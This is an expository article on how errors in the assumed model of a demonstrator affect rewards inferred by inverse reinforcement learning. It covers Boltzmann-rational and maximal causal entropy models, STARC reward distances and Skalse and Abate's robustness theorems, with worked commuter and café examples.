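# How Small Errors in a Model of the Demonstrator Affect the Reward Inferred from Behaviour

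## Inferring a reward through a model of the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with the recorded behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine, and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem formally in 2000, though economists had long studied a closely related problem under the name of revealed preference. Biologists have since used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it when people can demonstrate a task but nobody can write down a reward function that captures it.

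Some people use IRL only to build a machine that copies an expert, and it hardly matters to them whether the inferred reward is what the expert had in mind. Others use it to learn what the demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour they observe, wants. A wrong inference does the most harm in this second use, which is the main focus of Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

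Inferring goals from actions requires an assumption about how goals produce actions. This assumption, the demonstrator model, is always somewhat wrong. People discount the future unevenly, overestimate their luck and misunderstand the machines they operate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, point to decades of research on such biases and expect that nobody will ever have a perfect model. Learning the model and the reward together from data does not remove the difficulty. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner who infers both from a single stream of behaviour, with a bias towards the simplest joint explanation, always faces degenerate solutions. Since some error will remain, the question is whether a nearly correct model still yields a nearly correct reward.

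### A commuter with two routes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a starting state, a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

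$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher $J$.

A commuter starts each day at home. She can drive straight to the office or make a detour past a café. The café is open half of all mornings; when it is shut, the detour ends at the office. From the café, two equally good streets lead to the office, where the day's choices end. Her discount rate is 0.9, and her rewards are as follows.

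| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Home to office, direct | 5 |
| Home to café, by the detour | 1 |
| Home to office, by the detour, café shut | 2 |
| Café to office, coffee in hand | 10 |

The direct route is worth 5. The detour is worth $\tfrac12(1+0.9\cdot 10)+\tfrac12\cdot 2=6$. These two numbers are optimal action values, which the literature writes $Q^*(s,a)$: the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. They satisfy the recursion

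$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\Big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big).$$

The detour beats the direct route by a margin of 1. An observer sees only which way the commuter drives, not the table or the margin.

### Three models of how she chooses

A demonstrator model is a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Most IRL algorithms rest on one of three.

In the simplest model, the demonstrator is optimal. She takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ and, by the usual convention, chooses among tied actions with equal probability. Under this model the commuter makes the detour every day, and even a single direct drive has probability zero.

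The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ is the inverse temperature (many papers call it the "temperature"). At $\beta=1$, the commuter's margin of 1 makes her take the detour on $1/(1+e^{-1})=73$ per cent of mornings. At $\beta=5$ the share is above 99 per cent, and as $\beta$ falls towards zero it approaches 50 per cent.

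The maximal causal entropy model puts the randomness into the goal itself. The demonstrator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(s_t))\Big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy of her action probabilities, a measure of how evenly she spreads them, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The solution again has the exponential form, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and a "soft" action value in place of $Q^*$:

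$$Q^S(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\Big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q^S(s',a')/\alpha}\Big).$$

A smooth maximum, which also grows with the number of good options, now replaces the maximum in the recursion for $Q^*$. With $\alpha=1$, the commuter's choice between two equally good streets at the café adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the value of being there. The detour is now worth $\tfrac12(1+0.9\cdot 10.69)+\tfrac12\cdot 2\approx6.31$, the margin rises to 1.31, and she takes the detour on 79 per cent of mornings instead of 73. A maximal causal entropy commuter accounts for her own future randomness, whereas a Boltzmann-rational commuter may err today but values tomorrow as if she would never err again. Skalse and Abate find the maximal causal entropy model plausible as a description of limited rationality, since a person who knows she makes mistakes will avoid plans that a single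 mistake would ruin. Terminology varies somewhat across the field. Hong and colleagues call a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational when her probabilities come from soft action values, which is the maximal causal entropy model here.

### Running the model backwards

IRL inverts the function $f$. The most common way of doing so is maximum likelihood. Suppose that a vector of parameters $\theta$ describes the reward, and write $\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$ for the policy that the assumed model attaches to $\theta$. From $n$ recorded pairs of state and action, the learner (a person or a program) computes

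$$\tilde\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta),$$

the parameters under which the recorded actions were most probable. Let the only unknown be the margin of the detour over the direct route, and let the record show 73 detours in 100 mornings. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta=1$ the best estimate is the margin that predicts exactly 73 per cent, $\log(73/27)\approx0.99$. A Bayesian learner would compute a whole probability distribution over margins. Hong and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood because it copes better with large problems.

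As the record grows, sampling noise fades, and the learner in effect sees the demonstrator's policy itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, build their analysis on this limit. There is a true reward $R^*$. The demonstrator acts by a function $g$, so the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$. The learner believes that she acts by $f$, and settles on some reward $R_h$ for which

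$$f(R_h)=g(R^*).$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the same function, the model is correct. Any difference between them is misspecification. Hong and colleagues write $\pi^*$ for the true policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one, and their set-up is the same except that they keep the finite record.

Suppose the commuter is a maximal causal entropy demonstrator with $\alpha=1$, but the learner models her as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$. The learner sees her take the detour 79 per cent of the time, inverts the wrong function, and concludes that the detour beats the direct route by 1.31, when the true margin is 1. This error is small and, in this case, harmless, because the learner still ranks the better route first.

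The learner can infer a reward only if the equation $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$ has a solution, and for some choices of $f$ it has none. Suppose a learner who assumes optimality sees the demonstrator drive the direct route one morning in five and take the detour on the others. No reward fits this behaviour, because a margin of 1, or any other nonzero margin, predicts the same route every morning, and a zero margin predicts an even split. Skalse and Abate therefore require that $f$ be able to produce every policy that $g$ can. The Boltzmann-rational model meets this requirement whenever the demonstrator gives every action some positive probability.

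### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even a correct model of the demonstrator does not determine a unique reward. The commuter's table holds four numbers, but her choice at home depends only on the margin, which is one combination of them. Infinitely many tables give the same margin and so the same behaviour. Whenever two rewards put every policy in the same order, one can be turned into the other using only three kinds of change.

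Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later in time. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, and add to the reward of every move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way of speeding up learning without changing which policies are best. With $\Phi=10$ at the café and 0 elsewhere, the commuter gets 9 more for reaching the café and 10 less for driving on from it. The value of the detour before and after the change is

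$$\tfrac12(1+0.9\cdot 10)+\tfrac12\cdot 2=6,$$
$$\tfrac12(10+0.9\cdot 0)+\tfrac12\cdot 2=6.$$

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action and leaves the expected reward of that action alone. Finding the café open earns the commuter 1 on arrival, and finding it shut earns her 2. Change these to −1 and 4, and the average on arrival is the same:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 2=1.5,$$
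$$\tfrac12\cdot(-1)+\tfrac12\cdot 4=1.5.$$

Moves that never happen can likewise have any reward. The reward for driving from the office back to the café could be a million, and we couldn't detect it from any behaviour in this world.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by one positive constant. With a factor of 100 the two routes compare as

$$6>5,$$
$$600>500.$$

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions give the same ordering of policies exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. The demonstrator model determines how much of this ambiguity the learner faces. Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy policies stay the same only under potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Rescaling the reward changes them, because a commuter with a margin of 100 makes far fewer mistakes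 than one with a margin of 1. So if the model is correct, the learner recovers the true ordering of policies, and the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter as long as he uses the reward in the same environment.

Optimal behaviour reveals much less. A commuter who never takes the direct route might prefer the alternative by a margin of 1 or of 1,000. If there are more than two options, her behaviour also doesn't show how she ranks the ones she never picks.

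A wrong inverse temperature changes only the scale of the inferred reward. If the learner assumes $\beta=2$ and the truth is $\beta=1$, the learner infers a margin of 0.5 from 73 per cent detours, which is half the true margin. Every other margin is also halved, so the ordering stays the same. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that the ordering survives any error in $\beta$ or in the entropy weight $\alpha$. They also showed that the two models tolerate no other misspecification if the ordering must be exactly right. Their method sorts rewards only into equivalent and not equivalent, so it could not show whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong ordering.

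Shaping is harmless only at a particular discount rate, and redistribution only under particular probabilities. The trade of 9 now for 10 later is fair only at a discount rate of 0.9, and the swap between the open and the shut café is fair only if each has a probability of one half.

Hong and colleagues set ambiguity aside by assuming that exactly one parameter vector $\theta^*$ fits the data best under the true policy. They concede that this assumption is rather strong, but defend it by arguing that ambiguity and misspecification are separate problems. Fixing enough of the reward in advance can make the assumption true, as in the example with a single unknown margin. Skalse and Abate object that it fails in most real cases. This is a fair description of practice, but the theorems of Hong and colleagues still apply where the parameters are few and well chosen.

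### Measuring the error in the model

Calling a model "nearly right" requires a measure of distance between policies. The simplest is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two policies' action probabilities in all states. The Boltzmann-rational commuter takes the detour with probability 0.731 and the maximal causal entropy commuter with probability 0.788. Both choose between the two café streets with equal probability, so the policies differ only at home, and the distance between them is about 0.08.

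Hong and colleagues use the KL divergence instead, which for distributions $p$ and $q$ is $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\big(p(a)/q(a)\big)$. They put the true policy in the place of $p$. The average then runs over actions that the demonstrator really takes, as the data do, and the divergence becomes infinite if the model rules out something she sometimes does. From this they build two measures. The worst-case policy divergence takes the largest value over all states and all possible reward parameters:

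$$d^{wc}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)=\sup_{\theta}\,\sup_{s}\;D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\big).$$

The weighted policy divergence looks only at the true parameters, and averages over states in proportion to the discounted time $w^*$ that the demonstrator spends in them:

$$d^{w}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w^*}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

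For the commuter, the divergence at home is 0.0086. The commuter spends a tenth of the discounted time at home, and the two policies agree everywhere else, so the weighted divergence is about 0.0009. The worst-case divergence between the two models is about 0.012, which occurs under rewards that make the two routes nearly equal in value.

Using both measures allows stronger theorems. To prove that a small model error can ruin the inference, we should measure the error as strictly as possible, so that it is small in every state and for every reward. A lenient measure is better for proving that a small error is safe, because the guarantee then also covers models that are badly wrong about states the demonstrator never visits.

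### Measuring the error in the reward

Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards as the squared distance between their parameter vectors, $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$. They considered measuring how badly a machine would perform if it optimised the inferred reward, but decided against it. Inferred rewards are meant for use in environments where nobody has yet observed the demonstrator, and one can always construct an environment whose dynamics greatly amplify a tiny disagreement. They admit that the reward may not vary smoothly with its parameters, in which case a short distance between parameters is weak evidence that the rewards are similar.

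A deeper problem with Euclidean distance is that it can be large when two rewards rank policies the same way and small when they rank them in opposite orders. An example even smaller than the commuter's world has one state, the café counter, and three actions, ordering coffee, tea or juice, with rewards $R=(3,2,1)$. The rewards $R$ and $100R$ rank all policies the same way, yet their Euclidean distance is $99\cdot\|R\|_2\approx370$. The rewards $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ disagree about every pair of policies that differ in value, yet their distance is 0.0075. A learner who used this distance to judge whether it is safe to act on the inferred reward would be wrong in both cases.

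Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that remove the harmless differences before they measure anything. (The name abbreviates "standardised reward comparison".) The version that Skalse and Abate use for misspecification has three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from $R$ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length. There is always exactly one; call it $c(R)$.
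2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, which removes positive scaling. If the length is zero, leave it as it is.
3. Take the Euclidean distance between the two results and halve it, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

At the café counter all this is easy to do by hand. With a single state, potential shaping adds the same constant to every reward, and S'-redistribution has nothing to move. The smallest equivalent reward is therefore the one whose average is zero. Compare $R_1=R$ with a reward $R_2$ that swaps tea and juice:

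| Step | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for coffee, tea, juice | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 2) |
| Smallest equivalent reward | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Scaled to length 1 | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |

The vectors in the last row are 1 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.5. The same steps give a distance of 0 between $R$ and $100R$, and 1 between $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$. In general, the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 exactly when they rank them in reverse order.

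Two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$ are $2\sin(\varphi/2)$ apart, and the STARC distance between two non-trivial rewards is half that, $\sin(\varphi/2)$. A distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle gives a distance of 0.71. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which is inconsistent with their formula, though 60 degrees is still a large disagreement. The distance between any non-trivial reward and a trivial one, under which all policies are equally good, is also exactly 0.5.

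The case for STARC rests on what it implies about regret, the loss that comes from trusting the wrong reward. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the policy values under $R_1$ and $R_2$. A distance $d$ is sound if, in a given environment, there is a constant $U$ such that for all pairs of rewards, and all policies with $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

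Soundness means that if $\pi_2$ does at least as well as $\pi_1$ under $R_2$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ causes a loss under $R_1$ of at most $U$ times the distance between the rewards, where the loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under $R_1$. A distance is complete if rewards with the same ordering always have distance zero and there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for every pair of rewards, some such switch causes a relative loss of at least $L$ times the distance. A short distance is therefore sufficient for low regret when the distance is sound, and necessary when it is complete.

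Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. The reason is geometric. A policy can be represented by a vector of how often, in discounted terms, it makes each possible move, and $J$ is the dot product of that vector with the reward vector. Policies are then points in a many-sided solid, and a reward is a direction. The worst regret grows with the angle between two rewards' directions after they are projected onto the solid. Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors.

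At the counter, an even mix of coffee and tea earns 2 per order under $R_2$, the same as ordering only juice. Under $R_1$ the mix earns 2.5 and juice earns 1, so switching from the mix to juice loses 1.5 out of a possible range of 2, or 75 per cent, at a STARC distance of 0.5. Yet a machine that maximised $R_2$ would order coffee every time and lose nothing under $R_1$. Regret in this sense covers every move that the wrong reward would permit, including moves between mediocre policies that a competent optimiser would never make, and Skalse and colleagues call it a fairly strong notion. A large STARC distance therefore means that some move permitted by the wrong reward could lose a lot, but it doesn't show whether the best policy is different.

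They also checked how well various distances track a less demanding kind of regret, that of optimal policies alone, on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. A STARC distance correlated with this regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two older distances. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where one can only estimate the distance by sampling, noise inflated the estimates badly. The estimated distance between a reward and its shaped copy was 0.90, though the true distance is zero, while the estimate for the reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order.

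*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced EPIC, a measure of the distance between rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC is unaffected by scale, shift and potential shaping. It is affected by S'-redistribution, however, so two rewards that every standard demonstrator model maps to the same policy can be almost 1 apart. Even a perfectly correct model would therefore appear to fail if judged by EPIC.

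Squared parameter distance still has the advantage of measuring differences in the size of a reward, which STARC deliberately ignores. Under a noisy model, the size of the reward affects how often the demonstrator makes mistakes, so a learner who gets it wrong will predict the demonstrator badly. The choice of metric also determines whether a small policy error guarantees a small reward error. Under STARC, a continuous demonstrator model allows arbitrarily small policy errors to go with nearly opposite rewards. Squared parameter distance has a bound linear in the weighted policy divergence, provided that the log-probability of each action curves downward in the reward parameters at some minimum rate.

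Write $d_\Pi$ for the chosen distance between policies and $d_{\mathcal R}$ for the chosen distance between rewards. If the assumed model $f$ and the true one $g$ never differ by more than $\delta$, so that $d_\Pi\big(f(R),g(R)\big)\le\delta$ for every reward $R$, and the learner settles on an $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$, how large can

$$d_{\mathcal R}(R^*,R_h)$$

become?

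## When close policies come from distant rewards

If the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy demonstrator and measures the reward error by STARC, the worst error is 1, the largest possible value, however small $\delta$ is. Skalse and Abate first show that the worst error depends only on the assumed model $f$, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the true model $g$. They then show that every continuous $f$ allows the largest possible error.

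### Robustness to one model, and to all models nearby

Fix a tolerance $\epsilon$ for the error in the reward. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the distance $d_{\mathcal R}(R_1,R_2)$ is at most $\epsilon$.
2. Whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the distance $d_{\mathcal R}(R_1,R_2)$ is at most $\epsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
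4. $f$ and $g$ are different functions.

Condition 1 is the main requirement, with $R_2$ as the true reward and $R_1$ as the inferred one. Condition 3 guarantees that the learner's equation has a solution. Condition 4 only excludes the case where the model is right, since that would not normally be called misspecification.

Skalse and Abate use an example with four possible rewards to defend condition 2, which looks superfluous because the data come from $g$ and not from $f$. In the example, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are close together, as are $R_3$ and $R_4$, but the two pairs are far apart.

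| True reward | Policy under $f$ | Policy under $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_1$ |
| $R_2$ | $\pi_2$ | $\pi_1$ |
| $R_3$ | $\pi_2$ | $\pi_3$ |
| $R_4$ | $\pi_3$ | $\pi_3$ |

A learner who assumes $f$ could not tell whether $\pi_2$ came from $R_2$ or from the distant $R_3$. Condition 1 holds only because a demonstrator who acts by $g$ never follows $\pi_2$. Condition 2 excludes lucky successes of this kind.

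The definition so far concerns a single $g$, but a learner rarely knows how his model is wrong and wants a guarantee against every small error. A model $g$ is a $\delta$-perturbation of $f$ if $g\neq f$ and $d_\Pi(f(R),g(R))\le\delta$ for every reward $R$. The model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $\delta$-perturbation if it is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with every $\delta$-perturbation whose policies $f$ can also produce. This covers any flaw in the model that never changes behaviour by much. It is also relevant to sampling error, because a learner with a finite record sees only an approximation of the policy. After 100 mornings, the commuter's share of detours is still uncertain by about four percentage points.

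### Why only the assumed model matters

Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\epsilon/\delta$-separating if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$d_{\mathcal R}(R_1,R_2)>\epsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;d_\Pi\big(f(R_1),f(R_2)\big)>\delta.$$

Their Theorem 2 is that $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $\delta$-perturbation if and only if $f$ is $\epsilon/\delta$-separating, which means that rewards that are far apart must lead to policies that are far apart. The theorem holds for any choice of distances on policies and rewards, and the separating condition doesn't involve the true model $g$.

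Suppose first that $f$ is separating, and let $g$ be any $\delta$-perturbation of $f$ whose policies $f$ can also produce. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then

$$d_\Pi\big(f(R_1),f(R_2)\big)=d_\Pi\big(g(R_2),f(R_2)\big)\le\delta,$$

because $g$ never strays from $f$ by more than $\delta$. Since $f$ is separating, $R_1$ and $R_2$ cannot be more than $\epsilon$ apart, which is condition 1. Condition 2 follows in the same way, since two rewards with the same policy have a policy distance of zero. Conditions 3 and 4 hold by the choice of $g$.

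Now suppose that $f$ is not separating. Then there are two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ that lie more than $\epsilon$ apart although their policies lie within $\delta$ of each other. Define a model $g$ that swaps these two policies and otherwise copies $f$:

$$g(R_1)=f(R_2),\qquad g(R_2)=f(R_1),\qquad g(R)=f(R)\ \text{for every other } R.$$

This $g$ stays within $\delta$ of $f$ for every reward and produces the same set of policies as $f$. But a demonstrator who wants $R_1$ and acts according to $g$ behaves as the learner expects someone who wants $R_2$ to behave. The learner can therefore infer $R_2$, which is more than $\epsilon$ from the true reward, $R_1$, so $f$ is not robust.

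The published proof does not cover the case in which $f(R_1)$ and $f(R_2)$ are the same policy. The swap then changes nothing, so $g$ equals $f$. In this case condition 2 fails, so $f$ is not $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with any model. This repairs the proof as long as $f$ has at least one $\delta$-perturbation that uses only policies $f$ itself produces. If those policies all lie more than $\delta$ apart, no such perturbation exists, and the definition counts $f$ as robust because there is nothing to test it against. The theorem needs to rule this out, for instance by requiring $f$ to satisfy condition 2 even when no such perturbation exists.

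The contrapositive of the separating condition is that policies within $\delta$ of each other come from rewards within $\epsilon$ of each other. If $f$ meets this condition for every $\epsilon$, with a suitable $\delta$ for each, then the map from policies back to rewards is uniformly continuous, meaning that for each $\epsilon$ a single $\delta$ works for all policies. Skalse and Abate point out that this is a condition on the inverse of $f$, and that continuity of $f$ doesn't guarantee it. For example, a kitchen scale whose needle barely moves between two and three kilos is continuous, but a tiny error in reading the needle leaves the cook uncertain by a kilo.

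### Near-indifference

Under STARC, no continuous demonstrator model is $\epsilon/\delta$-separating for any $\epsilon$ below 1 and any $\delta$ above 0 (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 3). This includes the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models. The theorem holds whether the distance between policies is Euclidean or any other that becomes small whenever the Euclidean distance does. Since no two rewards are more than 1 apart, every model is trivially separating at $\epsilon=1$, so the theorem rules out every nontrivial tolerance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate's later long version, extends the result to any other sound and complete distance between rewards, with the smallest distance between two opposite rewards in place of 1.

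A counter that sells only coffee and tea is enough to see the failure. Let the demonstrator be Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, and compare two rewards:

| Rewards for coffee, tea | Probability of coffee | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.005, −0.005) | 0.5025 | (0.71, −0.71) |
| (−0.005, 0.005) | 0.4975 | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The two policies are 0.007 apart in Euclidean distance, and the KL divergence between them is 0.00005. The STARC distance between the rewards is 1, because one ranks coffee first and the other ranks it last. With rewards of ±0.0005, the Euclidean distance between the policies would be ten times smaller, and the STARC distance would still be 1.

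In general, let $R$ be any non-trivial reward. For every positive $t$, the rewards $tR$ and $-tR$ order all policies in opposite ways, so they are 1 apart. As $t$ goes to zero, both approach the reward that is zero everywhere, so a continuous $f$ must send both to nearly the same policy.

When a demonstrator is nearly indifferent between two options, much more ordinary habits have the same effect as swapping her behaviour for exactly two rewards. Suppose her preference alone would lead her to choose coffee 50.25 per cent of the time, but the tea is nearer, so she takes it half a percentage point more often than the model predicts. She then orders coffee 49.75 per cent of the time, and the learner concludes that she prefers tea. Hong and colleagues prove an instability theorem based on small biases like this in the observed actions. Sampling error can cause the same mistake even when the learner's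 model is right. If a demonstrator chooses coffee with a probability of 50.25 per cent, there is a 48 per cent chance that tea will be ahead after 101 orders. The learner would need about 154,000 orders for coffee to be ahead with a probability of 97.5 per cent.

This may matter little in practice. A demonstrator with rewards of ±0.005 hardly cares what she drinks, and a machine that always brings her the wrong cup reduces her reward by only 0.01 per order. STARC counts this as a total failure because it measures the loss as a share of the most she could lose, which is also 0.01. Skalse and Abate raise the same doubt, and expect rewards so close to zero to be unlikely, both as descriptions of real agents and as hypotheses that a learning algorithm would produce.

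The doubt is reasonable, though it doesn't cover every case. In the Boltzmann-rational model, only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects behaviour. Rewards of ±5 with $\beta=0.001$ give the same 50.25 per cent probability of choosing the better option as rewards of ±0.005 with $\beta=1$. Someone choosing between two pension funds may have a lot at stake and still choose almost at random because she doesn't understand the brochures. Behaviour close to an even split therefore shows that the preference is small compared with the noise, but the preference may still be large by other standards.

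### Fixing the size of the reward

Skalse and Abate argue that the problem remains even if we exclude rewards near zero, whether by requiring a minimum length $\|R\|_2$ or by scaling every reward to the same length. Their Theorem 3 covers both cases because it holds for any set of permitted rewards that contains every reward of some fixed length.

The proof pads a tiny preference with a large amount of reward that has no bearing on any choice. Start with a non-trivial reward $R$ that is orthogonal to all trivial rewards, the ones under which every policy is equally good. Shrink it to $tR$, and add a potential-shaping term $R_\Phi$ of whatever size brings the total to the required length $L$. The shaping term is trivial, hence orthogonal to $R$, and by Pythagoras

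$$\|tR+R_\Phi\|_2=\|-tR+R_\Phi\|_2=L.$$

Both sums belong to the permitted set, and they are still 1 apart because shaping preserves the ordering of policies. But the Euclidean distance between them is $2t\|R\|_2$, which we can make as small as we like. Since a sphere in a finite-dimensional space is closed and bounded, a continuous $f$ brings the policies together at the same rate wherever the pair lies on the sphere, as the proof requires.

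At the counter for coffee and tea, shaping that adds 0.7071 to every entry gives $(0.005,-0.005)$ and its negative a length of exactly 1:

$$(0.7121,\ 0.7021)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(0.7021,\ 0.7121).$$

The demonstrator orders coffee with the same probabilities as before, 0.5025 and 0.4975, and the STARC distance is still 1. Almost all of the length now measures how much she enjoys getting any drink. We cannot infer this from her choice between drinks, and no policy at this counter can change it.

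In the long version, Skalse and Abate state the theorem without the fixed-length condition. They acknowledge that the proof only shows a problem for rewards very close to zero, describe requiring a minimum size or normalising the rewards as a natural restriction, and discuss restricted sets of rewards in an appendix. They also say this is their only negative result that assumptions about the true reward could remove. Such assumptions don't help when the discount rate or dynamics are wrong, because every true reward then has a distant reward that produces the same behaviour.

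### Bounding the part that affects the ranking

A bound on $\|R\|_2$ fails under padding because $\|R\|_2$ includes reward that doesn't affect any decision. A better candidate is a bound on the length of $c(R)$, the smallest equivalent reward from the first step of STARC, because padding doesn't change $c(R)$. For the two padded rewards above, $\|R\|_2$ is 1 and $\|c(R)\|_2$ is 0.007.

Skalse and Abate's own description of tolerable errors points to the same quantity. They prove that a Boltzmann-rational $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ exactly when $g$ is different from $f$ and the demonstrator acts as $f$ would predict for a slightly altered reward. In symbols, $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that never moves a reward by a STARC distance of more than $\epsilon$. Apart from changes that preserve the ordering of policies, such a transformation can shift $R$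 by at most

$$\|c(R)\|_2\cdot\sin(2\arcsin\epsilon)\;\approx\;2\epsilon\,\|c(R)\|_2.$$

(The conference paper has $\epsilon/2$ in place of $\epsilon$. The long version corrects this to account for the halving in the definition of STARC.) The room for error is proportional to the length of $c(R)$ and does not depend on the length of $R$ itself.

So suppose that we admit only rewards with

$$0<m\le\|c(R)\|_2\le M.$$

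The rest of this subsection tests the reply about fixed lengths with an argument that is not Skalse and Abate's. It shows that for each $\epsilon$ above 0, the Boltzmann-rational model has some $\delta$ above 0 when both bounds are in place.

The model $f$ gives $R$ and $c(R)$ the same policy, so it is enough to consider rewards of the form $u=c(R)$. With the two bounds, these rewards fill a shell in a finite-dimensional space. The shell is closed and bounded, in other words compact. Given $\epsilon$, collect all pairs $(u,v)$ from the shell whose STARC distance is at least $\epsilon$. Scaling a reward to length 1 is a continuous operation everywhere except at zero, and the lower bound $m$ keeps the shell away from zero, so the set of pairs is also compact. On this set the policy distance $\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2$ is a continuous function, and a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum.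 Could the minimum be zero? Two rewards with the same Boltzmann-rational policy differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, so $c$ maps both to the same point and their STARC distance is 0, when it ought to be at least $\epsilon$. The minimum is therefore positive, and any positive $\delta$ below it makes $f$ $\epsilon/\delta$-separating on the shell. (If no pair is that far apart, any $\delta$ will do.)

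Theorem 3 still holds, but it applies only when the permitted set contains every reward of some fixed length. These always include trivial rewards with $c(R)=0$, which the lower bound excludes. The maximal causal entropy model is continuous and has the same invariances, so the same argument applies to it.

With two drinks, the lower bound would have been enough, because a stronger preference only makes the two policies differ more. We also need the upper bound when we add juice back as a third drink. The following table compares a demonstrator who prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice with one who prefers coffee to juice and juice to tea. The STARC distance between their rewards is 0.5 in every row, and only the strength of the preferences changes.

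| First demonstrator (coffee, tea, juice) | Second demonstrator | Share of coffee | Distance between policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.005, 0) | (0.01, 0, 0.005) | 33.5% | 0.0024 |
| (0.1, 0.05, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.05) | 35.0% | 0.023 |
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 66.5% | 0.22 |
| (10, 5, 0) | (10, 0, 5) | 99.3% | 0.0094 |
| (20, 10, 0) | (20, 0, 10) | 99.995% | 0.00006 |

The policies are easiest to tell apart in the middle. At the top both demonstrators choose almost at random, and at the bottom both almost always order coffee. In the last line, where the rewards are 20 times $(1,0.5,0)$ and 20 times $(1,0,0.5)$, the demonstrators order something other than coffee about once in 22,000 visits. The learner would have to wait for those visits to find out which one he is watching, and even then a very slight error in describing how people make mistakes would mislead him.

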